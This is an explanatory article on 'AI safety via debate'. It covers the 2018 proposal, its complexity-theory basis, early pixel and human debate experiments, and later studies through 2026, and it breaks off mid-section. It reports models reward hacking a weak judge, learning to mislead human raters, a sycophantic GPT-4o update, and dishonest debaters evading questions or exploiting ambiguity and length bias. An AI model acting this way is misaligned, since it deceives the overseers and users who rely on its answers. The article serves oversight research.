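# AI safety via debate: how it was proposed, set aside and taken up again, 2018 to 2026

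## How a debate between two AI systems is meant to help a judge

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, methods meant to let people, or weaker systems they trust, supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. OpenAI went on to test debate with people as both debaters and judges, found a serious problem in 2020, and largely stopped working on the method. Other groups have since taken it up again. Whether researchers dropped it too early depends a good deal on what the method requires of the debaters and the judge.

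### Why approval is not enough

Developers train most AI assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its outputs score well. This rewards answers that people approve of, and approval tracks correctness as long as people can recognise a good answer, even on tasks they could not perform themselves. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. When the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the rater to see, however, a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a correct one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that training therefore teaches the model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

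In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured this with an AI model as the rater. (RLAIF is RLHF with AI feedback in place of human feedback.) They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the verdicts of a smaller, weaker judge model. They knew the right answers but kept them out of the training. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, which researchers call reward hacking.

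The evidence with human raters is more contested. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and attributed much of the effect to bugs that made the training unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

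On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the influence of the main one. This fault was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days. Debate is meant to help a judge with errors that may go unnoticed, such as a subtle mistake in a long proof or a large program.

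### The game and its reward

Two AI systems, called Alice and Bob in the 2018 paper, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she loses. She also loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii, because Bob's objection to her original answer still stands.

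The judge in this example never compared every destination and did not need to know about passports beforehand. The debaters picked out the one line of argument that decided the choice. On a harder question, they do the same over more rounds, a process known as recursion. Each exchange narrows the dispute to a smaller subclaim, until it is small enough for the judge to decide.

The debate is a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, for example, took eight independent votes from their judge on each debate, and a debater who won six of them received a reward of 0.75 while the opponent received 0.25. This gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. Two debaters with a shared reward could instead agree on a consistent lie, and nobody has a definition of honesty that a computer could use to reward them both for being honest.

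The model trains by self-play, debating a copy of itself, as programs have done to reach superhuman strength at Go and chess. The two sides are equally capable, so a debater clever enough to invent a lie faces an opponent just as clever. As one side improves, the other has to improve too. After training, the system can answer without a debate, and the hope is that practice against a capable opponent has taught it to answer honestly.

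The method assumes what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds for a given judge and kind of question, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. In the 2018 paper, they leave the claim to be tested by experiment and list ways it could fail. People may hold on to a false belief whatever the debaters say. Training may also go in circles if both debaters become honest, get worse at spotting lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a copy that has gone back to lying. The DeepMind work ran into a simpler failure when critiques had no length limit. The model in Bob's role wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. A cap of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain itself.

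In the original design, both debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, researchers who know the correct answer instead assign one debater to defend it (the honest debater) and the other to defend a wrong one (the dishonest debater). They can then measure how often the judge chooses the correct answer, which is called judge accuracy.

### What to compare a debate with

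To tell whether a debate helped a judge, researchers need to know how accurate the judge would have been without it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked their judges for an answer both before and after the debate. In one of their set-ups, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 84.9 per cent of the time before reading debates and 90.4 per cent of the time after, so the debates added about 5.5 percentage points. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Most studies instead measure unaided accuracy in a separate condition, called direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the possible answers but has no help from any debater or adviser.

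A judge who does better with a debate than with direct answering may be gaining only from hearing a well-informed speaker, and not from the argument between two of them. Consultancy tests for this by having a single adviser, the consultant, argue for one answer while the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They also doubled the consultant's text limit, so that the judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in ordinary chatbot use, is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

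Consultancy is not a hard baseline for debate to beat when experimenters make half the consultants argue for something false, because a judge who believed every consultant would then be right exactly half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) give this warning in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where they found that debate outperformed consultancy on every task. They therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks correct, and found the judge about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, make open consultancy their main comparison because it lacks an opponent but does not force the consultant to argue for a false answer. Evidence for debate is strongest when debate beats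 both direct answering and open consultancy.

### Knowing more and thinking better

Debate is for systems more capable than their judges, and in 2018 no such system could hold a conversation. Irving and colleagues proposed experiments in which the debaters would know more than the judge instead of thinking better. Researchers create this information asymmetry by showing the debaters something they hide from the judge. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. In each round, the arguments and quotations together came to at most about 1.8 per cent of the length of an average story.

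In a capability gap, the debaters reason better or know more than the judge, even though nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues show the judge both the problem and the proposed answer, and measure the gap by how many problems each model can solve alone. In the pairing with the widest gap, the debater, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5 per cent of a set of abstract visual puzzles, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent.

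Debate's success when the judge cannot see a text may not carry over to cases where the judge has every fact but cannot follow the reasoning. When the text is hidden, a debater can quote the missing passage, and a certified quotation settles whether the passage exists, so part of what looks like good judgment is retrieval. Quotations will not solve the problem for a judge who cannot follow the reasoning, and the debaters have to break it into steps the judge can check. Irving raised this point in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

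### What a limited checker can settle

The theory of debate borrows from computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that classifies questions by how much computation they take to answer. The judge is modeled as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The program receives messages from helpers that have unlimited computing power but whose statements it cannot assume are true. Each set of rules for this exchange defines a complexity class, which contains the types of claims that the helpers can convince the program to accept when they are true but not when they are false.

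| Class | Rules of the conversation | What can convince the checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | The checker works alone. | Its own calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. |
| NP | One helper hands over a short written proof. | A solution that is easy to verify once found, such as a completed Sudoku. |
| MA | One helper hands over a short written proof, and the checker may toss coins and accept a small risk of error. | A proof that survives random tests, such as trying random numbers in two huge formulas that are supposed to be equal. |
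| PSPACE | Two opposed helpers take turns, for as many turns as the checker has time to follow. | The outcome of a perfectly played contest, such as a board game with a limited number of moves. |
| NEXP | A helper commits in advance to a proof far too long to read; an opponent points to places in it, and the checker looks only at those. | An exponentially long proof in which the opponent can find no faulty place. |

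Each class contains all those above it. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is larger than P. According to the 2018 paper, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, while a judge who checks a single system's answer can settle only problems in NP. Much of the proposal's appeal comes from that difference.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because the results assume perfect play. A complexity class describes what ideal helpers could establish, and a trained model may fall far short of ideal play. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set a more practical requirement, that the debater with the correct answer should have the advantage even when it, too, can do only a polynomial amount of work.

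### Amplification, and the other kind of debate

Debate grew out of amplification, an earlier idea of Christiano's. In amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier subquestions. An AI system answers those, the person combines the answers to resolve the original question, and the system trains on the result. It can then help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate "became a variant of that scheme", since successive arguments also break a large question into parts. The main difference is that in basic amplification a person has to think of the right subquestion, whereas in debate an opponent has an incentive to find it. To choose among a thousand holiday destinations, amplification needs about ten layers of pairwise comparisons, while in a debate Bob only has to name one place better than Alice's.

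"Multi-agent debate" is a separate line of work, popular since 2023, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and settle on a common one, often by vote. The aim is a better answer from the group, and there is no weaker judge to protect. Results from one field are therefore weak evidence about the other. *SLMJury* (2026), for example, had small models confer on whether a given answer was correct, and no group did better than its strongest member working alone. That is a reason to doubt committees of small models, but it doesn't show whether a weak judge gains from hearing two stronger models argue against each other.

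### From 2018 to 2026

- May 2018: Irving, Christiano and Amodei publish the proposal, with a theorem and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits.
- 2019 to 2020: OpenAI runs debates between people. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models the conditions under which honesty wins.
- December 2020: a post from the OpenAI work describes obfuscated arguments, which support a false claim through an error that neither debater can locate.
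- 2022: Parrish and colleagues find that short debates do not make human judges more accurate. In the autumn a group at New York University begins pilots for longer ones.
- November 2023: that group, Michael and colleagues, reports 84 per cent judge accuracy with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy. New theory appears in the same month with doubly-efficient debate.
- 2024: Khan and colleagues, and then Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, test debates between language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) moves from prompting debaters to training them.
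- 2025: Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a protocol against obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues sketch how debate could support the case that a system is safe.
- 2026: *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much of the judge's effort a debate requires. In August Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate training reduces reward hacking, and in October Carro and colleagues report that debates raised human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent accuracy, with mixed results for AI judges.

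Saying that researchers "set aside" debate after 2020 could mean any of four things. They may have stopped running experiments, in which case the gap ends by 2022. They may have stopped working on the theory, where this list has nothing between 2020 and late 2023. There may have been nobody whose job was to work on debate, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the method's merits, such as people changing employers. Or researchers may have stopped claiming that the method would work. Only the last would be a judgment on debate itself, and showing it requires evidence of what researchers believed at the time, because a gap in publications is compatible with any of the four.

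## The 2018 proposal and its first evidence

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues centered on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They presented one theorem and one small experiment on images, but neither could establish this claim. If it is true, they hoped, self-play would lead both debaters to become honest and stay honest. They also hoped that debate would make systems only slightly less capable, so that developers would have no reason to prefer an unsafe method. The theorem describes a judge for whom the central claim holds automatically.

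### One path through a tree

Replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time and never makes a mistake. With no debaters, H can settle only the questions it can calculate for itself. If Alice may offer a statement x in favour of "yes", H can also settle the questions in NP. If Bob may then reply with a statement y in favour of "no", Alice needs an x that survives every y Bob could choose. Longer debates add more turns. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

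∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀.

The proof uses a textbook theorem that every problem in PSPACE has this form, with a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of turns. If the formula is true, Alice always has a next statement that keeps her winning, and if it is false, Bob does. The debater with the right answer therefore wins a perfectly played debate.

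A debate with three turns is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose Alice opens, Bob replies and Alice closes, and each turn is a choice of left or right. There are eight possible endings, and H has a fixed verdict on each, with "yes" meaning that Alice wins.

| Alice opens | Bob replies | Verdict if Alice closes left | Verdict if Alice closes right | Who wins from here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
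| Left | Left | No | Yes | Alice |
| Left | Right | No | No | Bob |
| Right | Left | Yes | No | Alice |
| Right | Right | No | Yes | Alice |

If Alice opens left, Bob can win by replying right. If she opens right, she can win whichever way he replies. So the true answer is yes, and a perfect Alice opens right. Suppose Bob also goes right and Alice closes right. H accepts that ending without seeing the other seven. H's verdict on it is enough to settle the question, because a perfect Bob would have avoided this ending if he could. A debate of 100 such turns has about 10³⁰ endings, and H still looks at only one. Irving and colleagues compare this to a novice at Go, who cannot evaluate a champion's moves but can count the score when the game is over.

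In the same table, a single mistake by Alice or H can reverse the result. If Alice opens left, H ends up rejecting a true answer. If Alice plays perfectly but H wrongly says "no" to the ending right, right, right, Bob can go right on his turn, and Alice can't force a win with either opening move. Only one of the eight verdicts is wrong, but the better Bob plays, the more likely he is to find it. The theorem assumes that H never gives such verdicts. With a human judge, the argument depends on the central claim, because debate works only if the honest debater can usually find a reply that exposes the lie to that judge.

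### The work left to the debaters

Irving and colleagues give counting the primes in a huge range as an example of a PSPACE problem. A judge can quickly check whether any one number is prime, but checking every number would take far too long. In the debate, Alice states the total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob picks it out. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they reach a single number, which the judge can check.

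There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 15, claimed 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15, claimed 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15, claimed 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15, claimed 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

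The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and then tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Each round halves the range, so 200 rounds are enough for all the numbers below 2²⁰⁰, and the judge still tests only one of them.

But Alice has to know the count for the whole range before the debate begins. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a range of that size, far more than any real computer could carry out. Their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they list this among the simplifications that later theory should remove. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras name the same assumption as a limit on the original framework, because the honest debater may need an exponential number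 of steps to win.

Bob needs the computing power as well. Suppose he is sure that seven is too many but cannot count the primes in either half. He has to guess which half to challenge each round, and if he guesses wrong even once, Alice can defend true counts for the rest of the debate. His chance of reaching the false claim is one in 16 over four rounds and almost zero over 200, so in a long debate he will almost certainly lose even though he is right and the judge is honest. The obfuscated arguments problem, which emerged from OpenAI's work in December 2020, is a failure of this kind.

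*Debate is efficient with your time* showed that the judge could do even less work than the theorem required. In its version of debate, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a calculation of about a million elementary logical steps, the judge has to read at most 23 bits of the debate. But like the theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

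### Four or six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues first tried the game without words, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Before the debates, they trained it on randomly chosen pixels from the digits' strokes. It identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six such pixels and 48.2 per cent of the time from four. They did not train it further during the debates, because that would have meant giving it the correct answers, which a real judge will not have.

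Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had four or six. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not alter them. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's moves by trying 10,000 continuations and using the judge network to evaluate how they would end. This gave the search exact information about what would persuade the judge, which brought the game close to the perfect play assumed in the theorem.

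| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, digits not announced | Debate, digits announced first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, both debaters named their digits before revealing anything, and the judge compared only those two. Irving and colleagues replayed every image with all nine possible lies and counted it as a loss for the honest debater if any lie succeeded, so having only two digits to choose between did not by itself make the test easier. The honest debater did better because it had a definite lie to attack. If the liar says that a 5 is a 6, for example, the honest debater can reveal pixels at the top right, where most sixes are blank. When nobody had to announce a digit, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong answer, and could change course as the pixels appeared. With four pixels,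 more than two thirds of the improvement over random pixels came from making the debaters commit to a digit. In the holiday example, the rule that Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii likewise holds her to one answer.

The rules about evidence also helped the liar. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have disproved many of them by pointing to a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow debaters to point to black pixels.

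The experiment shows that honesty can have the advantage in a game of this form, but it is much weaker evidence about arguments in language. A revealed pixel is always genuine, whereas a debater using words can invent facts, misstate the opponent's case or make a bad inference sound like a good one. Irving and colleagues explained the result by supposing that an image contains more pixels that point convincingly to the truth than to a lie. Arguments about medicine or software may not share this property. The comparison with random pixels also favoured debate. Random pixels are a form of direct answering, and the experiment had no condition like consultancy, in which a single adviser would choose all the pixels, so it could not show how much the opponent contributed.

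People at OpenAI also played informal games in which they debated in words. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it in front of a third person who could not see it. They could say anything, true or false, but each could reveal only one genuine pixel per debate. Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below the spot, which narrows the dispute until a single pixel can settle it. She may not need to reveal hers. If she misdescribes a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so by not revealing it he in effect admits that she told the truth. The honest player usually won, but the players were colleagues trying out a prototype and kept no formal results.

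### What Irving and colleagues expected might go wrong

The 2018 paper lists ten reasons to worry, several of them about the judge. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A dishonest debater could exploit this by opening with a falsehood the judge already believes. Irving and colleagues thought their theorem suggested that, with a good enough judge, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate, but they did not know whether people are good enough judges. They proposed taking majority votes, selecting and training judges better, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

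*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this worry on 369 people. Each person read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include padding, jargon, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. That side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. But the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. The human judges were clearly open to manipulation, but a debate in which the opponent can respond might protect them better.

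Even an unbiased judge may not understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one small inference about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors". A judge who has never heard of either might still see that the conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept. Alice cannot switch to an error on another page, because she said this was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they did not claim that people could judge such a debate. They were also unsure about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, but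 Irving and colleagues could not say whether this works when the pieces combine in a complicated way.

Other objections concern the debaters. Real systems will never play perfectly, so debate's value depends on how they behave when they play fairly well. Irving and colleagues hoped that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument without setting out to mislead, but admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Self-play keeps them evenly matched, but both can still be too weak to find the flaw in an argument. A losing debater also has a reason to gamble on a misleading argument, just as a Go player who is behind may start a risky fight, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Scoring debates by the margin of victory would make this less tempting.

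Debaters can check a long simulation by halving it, as they did with the primes, as long as each step has only one correct outcome. But if the steps involve random events, Alice can pick a series of events that are each plausible but would almost never happen together, and Bob has no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took it up in 2023.

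### People in place of the machines

Researchers did not have to wait for better AI to study whether people are good enough judges. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. AI systems could not yet debate in natural language, and earlier tests of debate and similar methods had used only toy tasks. Irving and Askell thought that findings about human judges would remain useful even if the algorithms changed.

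They expected debate to magnify the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge willing to correct a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers than before, while one who enjoys having a bias confirmed would reward debaters for feeding it. Debate might therefore help if the judge's ability is above some threshold and do harm if it is below, though they called this only an intuition. Philip Tetlock's forecasting research encouraged them, because it had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and had shown that training improved people's forecasts. They thought researchers might be able to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

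An experiment would have to show whether the *winning* strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If the debaters are beginners, honesty may win only because they lie badly, and better liars might beat the same judge. The task also has to meet several conditions:

- The experimenters know the right answer, but the judge does not and finds the wrong one plausible.
- The debaters know more than the judge, who can still check some facts.
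- The full case for the right answer is too long for the honest debater simply to write out.
- Nothing except the arguments gives the liar away.

The cat-and-dog game fails the last of these. A judge can ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar will struggle because they have to invent the details, but an AI system might not.

Irving and Askell also described informal debates between experts at OpenAI. One was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, that is, whether a program can solve more problems efficiently if it can make random choices. The judge, a layperson who took little part in the debate, chose the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater had no way of noticing. In the next debate, about how fast a quantum computer could solve a notoriously hard logic problem, the judge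 could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed to have a fast method, and the honest debater eventually narrowed the dispute to one step in which the probabilities did not add up to one. The judge and several people who later read the transcript all identified the liar, though Irving and Askell did not present the transcript as data.

These two debates show how hard it would be to interpret the larger experiments. Irving and Askell worried most that debate would appear to work only because people may be reluctant or clumsy liars. They thought a negative result would be easier to believe than a positive one, since they expected supervision to become harder as AI systems grew more capable. Yet in the first of their own debates, the honest debater lost because of a problem they could fix by changing the rules, so a failure might count against one format rather than debate in general. When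 Irving and Askell announced the essay on OpenAI's website, they were starting the research there and hiring full-time social scientists to carry it out.

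## OpenAI's debates between people, 2019 to 2020

In the second half of 2019, a small OpenAI team called Reflection-Humans began the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell had called for, in which people played the debaters. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving were the main researchers, and contractors took part in the debates. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the first six months of work in *Writeup*, posted in February 2020.

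The OpenAI team compared the problem to paying an expert. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. Rules that rewarded human experts for honesty might also work for training AI systems. If no rules worked on people, the team expected trouble with systems whose expertise was superhuman. They therefore developed debate as a game by playing it, watching how the dishonest side won, and changing the rules.

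### Why the team stopped collecting votes

In the first plan, two debaters would take turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and many crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk would read the transcripts and vote. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might support either the correct or an incorrect answer. The second baseline was harder to beat and was close to what later researchers called consultancy, except that the judge had no adviser to question.

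The crowd workers rushed, even after screening, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging could not be the whole explanation. In theory, an honest debater can steer the argument to the flaw in the opponent's case, but in these debates the dishonest debater often managed to avoid this.

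The team's next target was for judges to choose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and for participants to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. This was stricter than the theory requires, since honesty is the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But a few human debaters cannot try every dishonest strategy, so a narrow win over the ones they did try would have been weak evidence that honesty beats them all.

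By the last quarter of 2019, the team was testing rules mostly in-house. When a debate failed, they tried to describe the problem precisely, designed a rule to fix it and played again. This was much quicker than collecting votes from crowd workers, and the team could see how a liar had won, which a percentage would not have shown. Once a set of rules held up, they planned to try to break it with harder questions, outside testers and perhaps a bounty.

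This way of working left Barnes and colleagues with almost no numbers to publish. *Writeup* gives no accuracy figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the judges were right 85 per cent of the time or 55, whether any one rule helped, or whether debate was already better than a single explanation. The same small group designed the rules, tested them and decided what counted as a failure, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, she said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for her work.

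OpenAI's target of 90 per cent also did not allow for partial success. The New York University group's 84 per cent in 2023 was considered good news for debate, but it would have been a failure by OpenAI's standard. The figure might have been quite different on an easier or harder task.

### Puzzles from *Thinking Physics*

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require careful thought about physical concepts but very little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and because the air weighs almost nothing, the ice melts into that same weight of water. The team wanted problems like this one, which confuse people who haven't seen them before.

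A good question had to be too hard for smart, attentive judges but not for the debaters, and no single argument could settle it immediately. The team avoided formal mathematics because they were fairly confident that debate would work there. They also needed debaters who understood why the answer was right. They dropped a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies because, although videos showed clearly what happens, neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation. Other questions proved unsuitable when someone tried to argue for the wrong answer and found that the wording allowed a reasonable case for it.

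The team also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could see only in short quotations. They chose physics partly because it forced the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as a person supervising a very capable AI system would have to. The New York University group later went back to hidden texts, where a quotation can often settle a dispute, so its better results do not show that OpenAI's team gave up on physics too soon.

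### Evasion and misleading frames

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters won largely by not answering questions. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater claimed not to understand what "varying" density meant and asked a different question. The judge had to keep track of which questions were still open, and each side ended up repeating its most persuasive point.

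Barnes told Filan that a more attentive judge would not have solved this. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a judge who knows no physics cannot tell which mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

The team's repair was to build recursion into the rules. In the version of February 2020, each round went as follows:

1. Both debaters write a case at the same time, made up of two to four claims and no more than 250 characters long.
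2. Each then writes objections to the other's case, within the same limit.
3. Each debater either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of their case, or challenges it.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections and nothing else.

This continues until nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge concentrates on the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

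The new rules also made both debaters write at the same time, so each had to make a case and attack the other's. Previously, a dishonest debater who went first could divide up the question in a misleading way, and the honest debater would spend the rest of the debate attacking that case without presenting their own.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. They wanted judges to look for proof of a lie, which is easier than weighing two whole arguments, and to accept any claim both sides agreed on. They worried that this assumption might not suit AI training. Early on, both debaters may be lying, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become a little more honest. One reader of *Writeup* suggested that the problem might partly solve itself, because the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first.

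Recursion let a dishonest debater mislead by saying only true things and arranging them to suggest a false conclusion. The honest debater had to pick a claim to dispute, but none of them was false. The team therefore added to each round the question of which answer was better, given everything the two sides had said in that round. The honest debater could choose to pursue that question and explain why the argument as a whole was misleading.

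OpenAI's researchers asked which answer was "better" because asking which was true had caused problems. A standard example from philosophy is "The king of France is bald". France has no king, and people disagree about whether this makes the sentence false or neither true nor false. Comparing answers avoids this dispute and allows a cautious answer to beat an overconfident one.

Judging which answer is better also involves the judge's values. A better answer is partly one that leads to better decisions, so a debater can argue about consequences as well as physics. Barnes gave Filan an example from American student debating, in which a team argued that the judge should choose its side because that would make debating more fun, which would be good for students. Filan asked why they could not simply tell the judge to pick the answer that corresponds more closely to reality. Barnes replied that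 whatever the instructions, a judge is still a person making a decision, and a debater can appeal to anything that affects that decision.

### The iceberg that meant two things

The iceberg problem is related to the ice-cube puzzle. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. One debater argued that the iceberg then sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

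An example with made-up numbers shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the ice weighs 920 kilograms and contains a 200-litre air bubble below the waterline. The iceberg has to push aside 920 litres of water to float, with or without the air.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ice | 720 litres | 920 litres |
| Trapped air | 200 litres | None |
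| Total | 920 litres | 920 litres |

The water level depends on the total displacement, so nothing spills. But "its displacement increases" is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice. If the honest debater disputes that claim, the liar can say they meant the ice and point to the rise from 720 litres to 920. If the honest debater accepts the claim but disputes that a spill follows, the liar can say they meant the ice and air together, and more total displacement would raise the water. No single meaning makes both steps true, but each round is about one narrow point, so the liar only ever has to defend one step.

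This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The honest debater can try to explain the trick to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in 250 characters. The judge also can't punish every ambiguous statement, because honest debaters make them too. Even "weight" caused difficulty, since it can mean an object's mass times gravity or the force with which it presses down, which is slightly smaller because the air holds the object up a little. The team expected more difficulty with subjects less familiar than floating ice.

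Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. That couldn't work, because an opponent could take the argument in too many directions. Barnes told Filan that Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on something similar in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting questions to an earlier version of the debater, who didn't know what had happened in the debate since then.

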